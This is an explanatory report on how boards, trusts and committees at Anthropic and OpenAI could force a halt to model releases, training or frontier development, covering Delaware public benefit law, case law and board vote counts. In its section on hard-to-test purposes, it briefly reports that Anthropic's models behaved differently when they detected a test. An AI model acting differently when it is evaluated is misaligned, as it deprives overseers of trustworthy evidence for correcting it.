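# Corporate governance mechanisms meant to make an AI company halt

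## Who can order a company to stop, and what "binding" means

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. Each has a body outside ordinary investor control whose job is to keep the company to its stated mission. Anthropic's is the Long-Term Benefit Trust (the Trust), which has up to five trustees with no financial stake in the company, who elect and remove a majority of its directors. OpenAI's is the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that appoints and can remove the directors of the for-profit company. The Foundation's board has a Safety and Security Committee, which can stop the release of a model.

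A lot of money now depends on both companies. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, and KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, by Reuters reporters, had put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press report, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute says the real test of such a company comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Few decisions made for the public benefit would cost a company more than stopping. Whether the Trust or the Foundation could force that decision depends on what has to stop and what kind of power each of them holds.

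### Four degrees of halt

The mildest halt is a delay to one release. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, imagines a case in which the safety team wants more testing, but customers have a delivery date, the company has reserved the computing capacity, and the finance chief expects a revenue shortfall that quarter. In Anthropic's process for such cases, an in-house testing group called the Frontier Red Team checks each model before release for abilities that would help cyberattackers. The company may then delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use.

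A company may still use a model internally, to write code and run experiments, when the public cannot get it. Restricting internal use rules out some or all of these uses. For example, a company might keep a new model out of its own research until testers had finished. Customers would not notice, but the restriction could hurt the company more than a late launch would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and reports Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this.

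Stopping a training run comes earlier in a model's life, during the long computation that produces the model. Suppose tests on a half-trained model show that it could help someone make a biological weapon, and the company stops the run. Its expensive chips then sit idle or move to other work, and some months later the company has no new product to sell.

The last degree is to stop frontier development altogether. The company would train no model more capable than those it already has, perhaps until it solved a specified safety problem, but it could keep selling its existing models. Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's filing that the company would slow frontier development only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

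The power to order one degree of halt may not extend to the next. The power to block a model's release doesn't apply while the model is still in training, and may not cover how employees use it afterwards. A larger halt also doesn't always include a smaller one. For example, a company that stops a training run can still release a model it has already trained.

### How a Delaware corporation is run

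Both companies are corporations under Delaware law, as are most large American companies. Stockholders elect the board of directors, which appoints the chief executive and can dismiss them, usually by majority vote in either case. The chief executive runs the company, which in this industry includes deciding how much computing power a project gets and when to release a model.

Stockholders do not give orders to managers. Even an investor with 90% of the votes who wants a product withdrawn has to elect directors who will have it withdrawn. That is why founders who want to entrench a mission often start with the election of directors.

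Anthropic elects its directors in two groups. According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading, the Trust holds a single share of Class T stock, which elects and removes the Class T directors but has no vote on general stockholder matters. The Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders, holds a single share of Class F stock, which has 50.1% of the vote on those matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, gives the split as four directors to three. Public investors get one vote for each ordinary Class A share, so the founders can always outvote them. At OpenAI, the Foundation appoints and removes every director of the for-profit company.

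Management decides whether to release a particular model unless the board takes over the decision, which a Delaware board may do. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement in Anthropic's prospectus to defer to the board on a release. A board that meets every few weeks can easily learn of a launch too late to do much about it.

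### What directors and trustees owe, and to whom

Directors have a fiduciary duty, the legal obligation of people who manage what belongs to others. Its two main parts are the duty of care, which requires directors to inform themselves before they decide, and the duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders rather than for themselves. In the ABC News report, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, uses Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter to show how this duty constrains directors. He argues that Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the directors' advisers that refusing it would have breached their duty, even if they had thought him the wrong person to run a public forum.

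Directors of an ordinary company may sometimes give up money for safety. Delaware judges scrutinise the price closely when a board sells the whole company for cash, but they review most other decisions under the business judgment rule. Under this rule, a court presumes that directors who had no personal stake, informed themselves and acted in good faith were serving the company, and it will not second-guess them because the decision lost money. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), however, Delaware's highest court held that directors had breached their duty of care by approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without having read the merger agreement. But the rule would normally protect a board that studied the test results and then delayed a launch.

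The business judgment rule protects a board that studies the results before deciding, whether it halts or launches. An outsider who thinks the directors should have halted will find the rule as hard to overcome as an investor angry that they did halt.

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm differ somewhat from ordinary companies because each is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance the stockholders' money, the interests of the people it affects and a stated public purpose. On safety and security decisions, OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' money. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring, counts 20 concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained, and ranks this one highest.

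A nonprofit has no stockholders, so no owner can vote the directors out, and in many cases the sitting directors choose their successors. The directors owe a duty to the charitable purpose, and the state's attorney general can enforce that duty. Frazier (2025), in *Why OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Matters to AI Development*, writes that when OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit, it in effect made a contract with California and Delaware to pursue its mission. The operating agreement for the for-profit subsidiary it set up in 2019 put that mission ahead of any obligation to make a profit. But Frazier doubts that state attorneys general still have the resources or the political will to police companies of this size.

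Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* quotes Anthropic's description of the Trust as a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law. In an ordinary trust, trustees hold property for named people, who can sue if the trustees neglect them. A purpose trust, which is rarer, holds property to advance an aim. The Trust's property is the Class T share, which carries no right to any of the company's money, and Anthropic (2026) adds that the trustees hold no equity in the company. Because a purpose trust has no named people who can sue, someone else needs the right to go to court when trustees do nothing. Sharma reports that Anthropic's trust agreement gives that right to the voting trustees, the company, the holder of the Class F share, and outside stockholders who together meet a high threshold.

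### Five kinds of power

News coverage tends to describe all these bodies as having "control" or "oversight", words that cover at least five different powers.

The most direct power is the power to give orders. Its holder can tell the company to do something or to stop, and the company has to comply. A chief executive has this power over employees, and a board has it over the chief executive. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee has it over certain matters. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release, according to WGMD's *DE Attorney General Kathy Jennings Completes Review of OpenAI Recapitalization*, a repost of the Delaware attorney general's announcement.

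A veto stops one action without replacing anyone. It works only where the action needs the holder's consent, so its value depends on how often the company needs that consent. Theo Francis writes in *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German edition of a Wall Street Journal report, that the Trust can block important decisions. Sharma identifies one narrow case that requires the Trust's consent. Under Anthropic's safety policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally judge whether the risk assessments and resulting plans are adequate. But both the board and the Trust must approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to the risks other companies' AI already poses.

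The Trust and the Foundation mainly hold appointment power, the power to choose and remove directors. Because a board can impose any of the four degrees of halt, this power can lead to any of them, but only indirectly. The holder has to find directors who agree, those directors have to win a vote, and the chief executive then has to obey or leave. Even a dismissed chief executive may return, as Sam Altman did within days of his removal by OpenAI's nonprofit board in November 2023.

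The power to sue belongs to anyone the law or a contract allows to bring a case. Lawsuits are slow, and they generally enforce some promise other than a promise to stop. California's attorney general signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, and a party to an agreement can ordinarily ask a judge to enforce it. Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) records that Delaware's attorney general secured a right to advance notice of significant changes in governance. That notice makes a lawsuit easier to prepare.

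The power to advise is the most common and the easiest to mistake for a stronger one. In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) says that its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, makes recommendations to leadership, while the Safety and Security Committee can delay a release until its concerns are resolved. Anthropic says the Trust both selects directors and advises the board and leadership. Advice can carry great weight when the adviser can also dismiss the people receiving it, but advice alone leaves the decision with them.

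### When a promise to stop is binding

Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 listing, but the words had no legal force, as the Associated Press points out in the ABC News report. Many statements about AI safety have the same legal standing, though others have much more.

A rule binds a chief executive if the chief executive cannot cancel it alone and somebody who wants it kept can punish a breach. A policy that management is free to rewrite does not meet the first condition, however strict its wording. A clause in the corporate charter is harder to cancel, because changing a charter takes a vote of the board and usually of the stockholders too. But the clause may still go unenforced if the only people entitled to sue would rather have the revenue. A rule can also meet both conditions and cover too little. For example, a binding power over releases does not help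 if the company's most dangerous model is one it never releases.

Sharma proposes that boards test themselves on three things: authority to pause, money to sustain the delay, and consequences for anyone who bypasses the rules. Authority needs splitting up further, because a body may be able to start a halt that somebody else can cancel the next day. That gives five questions to ask of any power to halt:

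1. Who can trigger the halt?
2. Which of the four degrees does it reach?
3. Who can override it, either by cancelling the decision or by abolishing the power?
4. Who can enforce it if management carries on regardless?
5. Could the company bear the cost?

The override question is important at Anthropic, where Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the Trust. Sharma suggests that, before the board approves a launch, the finance chief model a 90-day delay and work out which computing bills would continue, what the company would still owe its customers and what would happen to its cash. The authority to pause is worth little if the delay would cause a financial crisis.

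In an ordinary Delaware company, which lacks the special bodies that Anthropic and OpenAI have, the chief executive or a majority of the board can order a halt of any degree at any time. The board can reverse the chief executive, and the stockholders can replace the board. If management and directors both want to continue, hardly anyone outside has a right to make them stop, and the stockholders, who do have votes, would lose money from a halt. The special bodies therefore make a difference only when a company's leaders do not want to halt.

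The main bodies and officers inside the two companies' structures held these powers as of December 2026:

| Company | Body or officer | Kind of power | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | Appoint and remove; veto; advise; sue | Four of seven directors; approval of certain risk reports; advice to board and leadership; voting trustees can enforce the trust agreement |
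| Anthropic | Founder LLC (Class F stock) | Appoint and remove; sue | 50.1% of the vote on the other three directors; can enforce the trust agreement |
| Anthropic | Board of directors | Order; appoint and remove; veto | The company's business; the chief executive; approval of certain risk reports |
| Anthropic | Chief executive, with the Responsible Scaling Officer | Order | Whether risk assessments, and the development and release plans based on them, are adequate |
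| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | Appoint and remove | Every director of the for-profit company |
| OpenAI | Safety and Security Committee | Order | Safety measures, up to halting a release |
| OpenAI | Board of the for-profit company | Order; appoint and remove | The company's business; the chief executive |
| OpenAI | Chief executive or a delegate | Order | Whether a model is safe enough to release |
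| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Advise | Risk assessments and recommended safeguards |

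## What public benefit law lets directors do, and what it does not make them do

The boards of Anthropic and of OpenAI's for-profit arm can each order any of the four degrees of halt. Both operate under Delaware's 2013 statute on public benefit corporations, which gives directors more grounds for ordering a halt but leaves the decision to them.

### The three-way balance

A company becomes a public benefit corporation through its charter, the founding document it files with the state. Under section 362 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, the charter must name at least one public benefit. This can be almost any good effect, or reduction of a bad one, on people or interests other than the stockholders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of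 ...".

Under Section 365, the directors must then balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of the people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. Neither section ranks the three or sets a minimum weight for any of them.

Section 365(b) treats directors who do the balancing as having met their duties to the company and its stockholders if they informed themselves, had no personal stake in the outcome, and did not choose something that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Under the same subsection, directors do not owe a duty to members of the public just because those people have an interest in the public benefit. A person whom a model might harm therefore cannot sue the directors for balancing badly, which only stockholders with enough shares can do.

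Two further provisions favour the directors. Owning shares in the company does not by itself give a director a conflict of interest, unless it would do so at an ordinary company. A director who stands to make a fortune from a launch may therefore still be "disinterested" when voting on it. And unless the charter provides otherwise, directors without a conflict who fail to balance the required interests have not acted in bad faith or disloyally. Bad faith and disloyalty are two of the breaches for which a Delaware charter cannot excuse directors from paying damages, so if the charter has the usual clause excusing them for other breaches, directors who get the balance wrong will normally pay no damages.

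### What an ordinary company's directors must aim at

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company have the single aim of maximising its long-term value for stockholders, according to *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties* (Greco and Guarnera, 2026). They may consider the interests of everyone else only as a means to that end. How much this limits a board in practice depends on what the board is doing.

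The best-known case concerns craigslist, a classified advertising website that charged only for job ads in some cities and apartment listings in New York. Its two controlling stockholders, Craig Newmark and James Buckmaster, ran it largely as a community service, though eBay had bought 28.4% of the shares. After eBay launched a rival site in 2007, the two men adopted a rights plan, or "poison pill", which dilutes the holding of any investor who buys beyond a set limit. They said the plan would protect craigslist's culture after their deaths, when eBay might buy their heirs' shares and start charging for more ads. The judge in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark* (Chandler, 2010) found that no reasonable threat justified the plan and cancelled it. He reasoned that craigslist had chosen to be a for-profit company and had accepted eBay's money, so its directors had to promote its value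 for the stockholders (passage reproduced in Litigation & Trial's *eBay v. Newmark*, 2010).

Chandler cancelled craigslist's poison pill but left its free advertisements alone. He held that directors may not use a poison pill to defend a strategy that "openly eschews stockholder wealth maximization", a phrase quoted in Skadden's *The eBay Decision* (2010). He reviewed the pill under a demanding test because it was a takeover defence. He applied the lenient business judgment rule to another measure, a change in how craigslist elected its board, and let it stand. *The Corporate Objective after eBay v. Newmark* therefore disputes the common view that the case forbids ordinary companies to pursue social aims. The business judgment rule would normally also cover a decision about when to launch a product.

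The single aim constrains directors most when they sell control of the company. In *Revlon* (1986), Delaware's highest court held that they must then seek the best value reasonably available for the stockholders. Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* that judges in these cases generally check whether the directors ran the sale reasonably, instead of presuming that they did. The Twitter sale, Gadinis's example, was such a case because Musk's bid was too high for the directors to refuse on the stockholders' behalf. In the Associated Press report, Gadinis describes this as the situation that a public benefit charter should prevent. Directors with such a charter could have considered how the sale would affect public debate.

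The sale of a company matters to halts because a long halt could lower the company's share price and attract a buyer who planned to end the halt. Delaware's Court of Chancery first ruled on how *Revlon* applies to public benefit corporations in July 2026, in *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students, was short of cash. Two investment funds that already owned about a quarter of its stock offered a rescue that could raise their stake to nearly 85%, and a committee of independent directors accepted. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

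The court dismissed the case, holding that these directors have no duty to get the highest price when the company is sold, because such a duty would contradict the three-way balance (Sidley, *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors*, 2026). It left open whether judges should review such sales more strictly than other decisions. The Court of Chancery is a trial court, so Delaware's Supreme Court may yet take a different view.

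### A stockholder sues over a halt

Suppose a company worth $100 billion has finished a new model and would earn $3 billion more by launching it now than by waiting six months. Its testers have found signs that the model could help someone build a biological weapon. They guess that an immediate launch has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that would make the company's shares worthless and do $1 trillion of damage to other people. Six months of work would remove the danger. The board decides to wait, the share price falls, and a stockholder sues.

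If the testers' guess is right, launching immediately would cost the stockholders an expected $1 billion, or 1% of the company's value. They would also gain $3 billion in extra profit, leaving them $2 billion ahead. The directors chose to wait because the expected damage to everyone else is $10 billion.

At an ordinary company, the directors would rely on the business judgment rule and would probably win. The 1% is only a guess, and if the true figure is above 3%, waiting is better for the stockholders too. A judge would not second-guess informed directors who feared it was that high. Their case would be weaker if their minutes recorded that they accepted the 1%, knew that waiting would cost the stockholders $2 billion on average, and waited anyway for the public's sake. The stockholder could then quote Chandler on what "Inc." has to mean. So ordinary directors can halt as long as they can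 honestly give a reason that serves the stockholders.

Directors of a public benefit corporation can record the $10 billion in the minutes. To win, the stockholder would have to show that section 365(b) doesn't protect their decision. The directors meet the section's requirement to be informed, because they read both the testers' report and the revenue forecast. They were also disinterested, since none of them had money in a rival that would gain from the delay. In *Drakes Landing* the court took the remaining condition to rule out only waste, which according to Sidley means that the company receives essentially nothing in exchange. Six months of work on a dangerous fault clearly has value, so it isn't waste.

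### The same evidence, and the board carries on

Now suppose the same directors read the same report and launch. A stockholder who invested because of the company's mission sues them for neglecting it.

The directors could defend the launch in several ways. They might have given the public's interests some weight by counting each dollar of harm to outsiders as ten cents. That reduces the $10 billion of expected harm to $1 billion, less than the $2 billion that the stockholders expect to gain. Any figure below 20 cents gives the same result. Or they might have counted the harm in full but thought the testers too pessimistic, and put the chance of disaster at 0.1%. Expected losses to stockholders and the public would then total $1.1 billion, against $3 billion of extra profit. The directors could also argue that launching serves the public benefit, because the model will speed up medical research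 or because customers would otherwise go to a less careful rival.

Section 365 does not rule out any of these answers. It protects the directors on the same three conditions as before, and the rise in the value of their own shares does not disqualify them. The statute therefore permits a halt but does not require one. OpenAI's directors may consider only the mission when making safety decisions, so they would have to ignore the stockholders' gain, but they could still conclude that a launch served the mission.

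The law does push boards to consider the danger before they decide. Directors who approved a launch without asking for the test results would have trouble showing that they had informed themselves. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) warns that the public benefit form is not "a free pass" and advises directors to keep a clear record that they considered every interest. But this pressure may be weaker than it looks. In *Drakes Landing*, the stockholders lost partly because they had complained only about the directors' search for a better price. By Sidley's account, they needed to show that the directors had failed to inform themselves on all three interests. The court was not deciding a case about safety, but read literally, that requirement would also defeat a stockholder who could show only that the board had ignored the danger, since the board may still have studied the revenue forecast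 closely.

### A shield for willing directors, and a purpose that is hard to test

Lawyers who advise these companies regard protection from lawsuits as valuable in itself. Simmerman and colleagues conclude that a board which acts on good information, without conflicts and with a rational purpose should have "significant protection and flexibility". Their firm, Wilson Sonsini, also acted for Anthropic on its stock market listing, but the other firms read the case the same way. Directors who already want to halt gain much from this protection, because they can give their real reason and refuse a high bid from a buyer who would resume at once.

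Gadinis (2026), in *Berkeley Law professor*, cites the founders' letter in Anthropic's prospectus, which says the company held back its most capable model until it had built satisfactory safeguards, at the cost of substantial revenue. The public benefit statute did not require this. The business judgment rule would probably have protected the same choice at an ordinary company, so the episode is better evidence of what Anthropic's leaders wanted than of what public benefit status adds.

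According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the public benefit corporation form legally permits directors to balance public interests against stockholder value, but it does not make them directly accountable to anyone other than stockholders or align their incentives with the public's. Anthropic designed the Trust to provide that accountability and those incentives.

Critics object that nobody can tell whether a company is keeping to a purpose as broad as Anthropic's. The experts in the Associated Press report think the company has wide leeway in deciding how to measure its benefit to society. Kreps adds that people inside the Silicon Valley "bubble", convinced that their work is good for humanity, may not ask the right questions about it. MPower could count the students it lends to, but there is no such measure for "the long-term benefit of humanity", so a company could plausibly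 argue that either a launch or a halt serves it.

The reporting rules do little to make a company's purpose testable. Under section 366, the board sets its own objectives and its own standards for measuring progress, and must report its progress to stockholders at least every two years. The report need not be public. Goodwin's *New Amendment to Delaware General Corporation Law Solidifies Delaware’s Status* (2020) notes that many other states require an outside evaluation and a public report every year. A Delaware company can write such requirements into its charter or bylaws. Its charter can also make a director's failure to balance the required interests a breach of the duty of loyalty.

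Gadinis is worried about monitoring, which he thinks Anthropic still needs to improve. He notes that the company has warned investors that its models have behaved differently when they detected a test, and that its monitoring does not cover every use of the models. Directors can satisfy the law by studying the information they have, even if it does not reveal the danger.

### Leaving the form

A company can also stop being a public benefit corporation. Delaware used to require the holders of two-thirds of the outstanding shares to approve a move into or out of the form, but amendments that took effect in July 2020 cut this to a majority (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). Section 363 now requires no special vote, so the board proposes the change and a majority of the voting power approves it, as is usual for charter amendments.

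This made it easier to become a public benefit corporation as well as to stop being one. Veeva Systems, a software company that was already publicly traded, became one in 2021. At Anthropic, the founders' Class F share carries 50.1% of the general stockholder vote, which could be enough on its own to approve giving up the status, unless the charter requires more. But the board would first have to propose the change, and the Trust elects most of the board. If a company did give up the status, its directors would return to the single aim of stockholder value and would have to justify any later halt as serving that aim.

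xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, has dropped its benefit status. It began in 2023 as a benefit corporation under Nevada law, with the purpose of having a "material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada's rules were stricter than Delaware's in one respect: The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure* notes that xAI had to obtain an outside assessment and publish a report every year. It ended the status in May 2024, according to state records that CNBC found and MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* describes. The change attracted so little notice that in spring 2025 Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, still discussed xAI beside OpenAI and Anthropic as a company whose unusual structure grew out of concerns about AI safety. xAI was a private company at the time. A listed company such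 as Anthropic could not leave so quietly, because it would have to put the change to its stockholders in a public filing.

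## How Anthropic's trust could bring about a halt

Public benefit law lets a company's directors decide whether to halt, and at Anthropic the Trust chooses four of the seven directors. The trustees cannot order the company to stop anything. A trustee who wants a model held back has to find out about the danger, then persuade management or the board. If neither agrees, the Trust can change who sits on the board.

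### One share and a slow phase-in

Anthropic created the Class T stock in 2023, at the close of its Series C funding round, and planned for the Trust's power to grow in stages. John Morley, David Berger and Amy Simmerman, Anthropic's outside lawyers on the design, explain that the Trust would at first elect one of the board's five directors, then two and eventually three, as time passed or the company raised more money. Anthropic promised that the Trust would elect a majority within four years in any event. It chose a gradual handover because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought that young companies often work best when few people have to agree.

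The charter set the last stage for 24 May 2027 or, if earlier, eight months after the board determined that the company had raised $6 billion. A commenter on *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, so the Trust could probably already choose three directors. Even if the board made its determination as late as November 2024, the eight months ended in July 2025. The Trust's directors became a majority nine months later, on 14 April 2026, when the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, to a board that had grown to seven. Ewan Kingston, a professor of business ethics, quotes Anthropic's announcement of the majority and answers "Kinda" to the question of whether the company has kept its promise.

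Anthropic beat its own deadline by a year, but the Trust's majority on the board lasted only about a month because Jay Kreps, one of the Trust's earlier choices, resigned in May. His seat was still empty on 7 October, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a seat-by-seat account of the board. It was also empty three weeks later, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news site's summary of a TechCrunch report.

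The Trust's three remaining directors were Narasimhan, the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. The other three directors were Dario Amodei, the chief executive; his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Before the listing, common stockholders elected the Amodeis, and investors with preferred stock elected Razavi. The founders now decide all three seats through their Class F share.

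The listing did not change the Trust's four seats. According to Anthropic (2026), investors bought 1.127 billion Class A shares at $83 each, about $93.5 billion in total. None of those shares carries a vote on the Trust's directors. Lichtenberg (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Class T share also has no expiry date.

### The trustees and the complaint about their expertise

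Trustees serve one-year terms, so that their colleagues regularly reconsider them. Anthropic's board chose the first five after a year of searching and interviewing. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, but they must first consult Anthropic's directors and chief executive. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that relying on five people is "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' part in choosing the first trustees could help preserve the mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

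Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, is the only one of the Trust's original five trustees still serving. He also runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, stepped down in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's work. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, left in April 2024 for the US AI Safety Institute, according to a comment on *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*. Kanika Bahl and Zach Robinson, who both run nonprofits, finished their terms in January 2026. Going by these dates, the Trust has not had all five trustees since December 2023.

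The most awkward departure was Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's. A former justice of California's Supreme Court, he joined the trust in January 2026 and left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*). Trustees may not own shares, but evidently they may take a senior job at the company they have been overseeing. Whatever Cuéllar's own reasons for leaving, that prospect could make a trustee reluctant to fall out with management.

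Three other trustees served with Shah as of October 2026. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in the summer, and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist, joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant.

Critics complain that the trustees lack expertise in AI safety, and they have a point about the current four. Anthropic's October registration statement lists AI safety first among the trustees' intended fields, but none of the four made a career in it. Christiano made his career in AI safety, and he has been a director of the OpenAI Foundation since September 2026.

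Anthropic explains its choice of trustees by their character and their experience running institutions. In Anthropic's announcement of Bernanke's appointment, Shah praised the "expertise, independence, and sound judgment" Bernanke showed in leading the Federal Reserve through the financial crisis, and called that the standard for trustees. Daniela Amodei said Stubbs had followed the evidence even when it went against the prevailing view in his field. When Cuéllar joined, Anthropic (2026) said the Trust's membership reflects AI's likely effects on health, security and society as well as on technology and business.

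A halt would require both technical judgment and steadiness under pressure. Trustees without a technical background will struggle to judge a disputed test result, especially when the people explaining it to them work for the company. The trustees would also have to stand by an unpopular decision for weeks while the share price falls, and a central banker who has been through a financial crisis has practice at that. They can get technical help, because their agreement with the company lets them ask for resources as well as information. Giving the vacant seat to a safety researcher would help more, since the other trustees could then consult a colleague who did not depend on Anthropic for a salary.

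### Notice, and the reported power to block decisions

Suppose Anthropic plans to launch a new model in three weeks, and its testers disagree about whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. One trustee would want to postpone the launch until the testers settle the question, but hasn't yet heard about the dispute.

The Trust has a right to advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business. Loops gives as examples the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares. An ordinary launch may not count as a transfer, because customers use the model over the internet without receiving a copy. A new training run, or a decision to let staff use a model internally, seems even less likely to count.

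So the trustee may have to ask the company for information. Morley and colleagues describe a broad right to request any information reasonably appropriate to the Trust's purpose. The company can refuse in some cases, such as to protect customers' confidential information or avoid a clearly unreasonable amount of work. It might answer within days, but the trustee has to suspect something before asking. Shah and Fontaine each run another organisation and Stubbs is a professor, so they are unlikely to follow Anthropic's testing day by day.

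Sources conflict on whether the Trust could forbid a launch that the trustee found out about. The Wall Street Journal report in Bilanz says the Trust can block important decisions, but it appeared on 22 October 2026, when the rules governing the Trust were still undisclosed. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the registration statement Anthropic published four days later explicitly denies the Trust any authority over day-to-day management or setting strategy.

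Some of the confusion about the Trust's rights may come from the term "protective provisions." In a start-up's charter, such provisions usually give a class of investors a veto over a list of actions. Anthropic uses the same term for the Class T provisions, but by its description they require only that the Trust receive notice. The Trust's one known approval right, under the safety policy, covers certain risk reports. As far as the public documents show, the Trust can block any other decision only through directors who are willing to block it.

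This fits what Anthropic said in 2023, when it expected the board to make the important decisions and the Trust to stay out of day-to-day matters and ordinary commercial strategy. The Trust was meant to focus on long-range questions, such as whether the company's leaders had an incentive to check future models for catastrophic risks instead of racing to be first to market. A dispute over one launch falls somewhere between the two, and management could plausibly call the launch an ordinary commercial decision.

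### Advice, and the release of Claude Mythos Preview

A trustee's quickest move is to talk to management. Trustees advise on critical decisions, particularly those involving AI's risks, and a phone call could get a launch postponed the same day. A chief executive who expects to lose a board vote may prefer to announce the delay himself. But he can also decline, and a trustee acting alone has no further power, because only the Trust as a whole can decide to use its power over the board.

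Trustees reportedly gave advice of this kind in 2026, when they encouraged Anthropic to limit the release of its model Claude Mythos Preview. That April the company offered the model only to selected organisations because of its skill at hacking. The founders' letter in the prospectus appears to describe the same decision as one that cost substantial revenue. If the report is right, the trustees took part in decisions about the company's most dangerous model before the public could use it, which is more than their formal notice rights seem to guarantee. But management evidently wanted to restrict the model too, so the episode is weak evidence of what would happen if the trustees wanted a halt and the chief executive did not.

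### Counting the votes

If the chief executive refuses to postpone a launch, a trustee can take the matter to the directors. The four directors elected by the Trust have the same legal duties as the others, so a trustee can show them test results and argue for a delay but cannot tell them how to vote.

A halt would naturally begin with the board's safety and risk committee, whose members are Narasimhan and Liddell, according to KSL. Both are Trust appointees by loops's count. They could question the testers before the full board meets. A Delaware board may delegate many of its decisions to a committee, so a majority of the board could also give these two directors standing authority to hold back a launch, which would save time in a crisis.

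Without such a delegation, the full board has to vote. Directors can act without a meeting only if every one of them consents, so somebody has to call one. The company's bylaws determine who can do that and how much notice the others get, which for an urgent meeting is often a day or two. Under Delaware's default rule, a motion passes if most of the directors present support it. If all the directors attend and the three whom the Trust did not choose oppose a halt, the vote goes as follows:

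| Trust seats filled | Trust directors in favour | Vote for and against | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four | Four | 4–3 | Halt |
| Four | Three | 3–4 | No halt |
| Three | Three | 3–3 | No halt |
| Three | Two | 2–4 | No halt |

With a full board, the Trust's four directors can impose any degree of halt over everyone else's objections if they all agree. If one of their seats is vacant, they need the support of Razavi or one of the Amodeis. Both Amodeis, as co-founders, have a great deal of money at stake. By Lichtenberg's figures, each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the offering price, though each has pledged to give away 80% of their equity.

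A vacancy also makes it harder to hold the meeting. Delaware's default quorum is a majority of the whole board, counting empty seats, so Anthropic's seven-seat board needs four directors present. Four Trust directors could meet and vote without the others, but three could not.

Before the listing, Anthropic's charter let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was also a director and had no conflict of interest in the vote. This rule may not have survived, because loops expected the company to amend the charter again just before the listing closed. The rule hardly matters for a motion to halt. If Dario Amodei opposes the halt, the motion fails whether he breaks the tie or the tie stands, and if he supports it, he can order the halt himself.

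The tie-break matters much more when management needs the board's approval. Suppose the company needs a board vote to sign a large contract for new data centres to train its next model. Three Trust directors who think the company should slow down vote against it, and the other three vote in favour. If the chief executive can break the tie, he or she approves the contract. Otherwise the contract fails, so the Trust's directors can prevent an expansion even when they cannot order a halt.

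### Replacing a director

Suppose all seven seats are filled, and one of the Trust's directors sides with management, so the motion to postpone the launch fails by four votes to three. The Trust can remove that director and elect someone else. It is the only holder of its class of stock, so it doesn't need other stockholders' votes. If the trustees decide by majority, the worried trustee needs two others to agree, whether there are four trustees or five.

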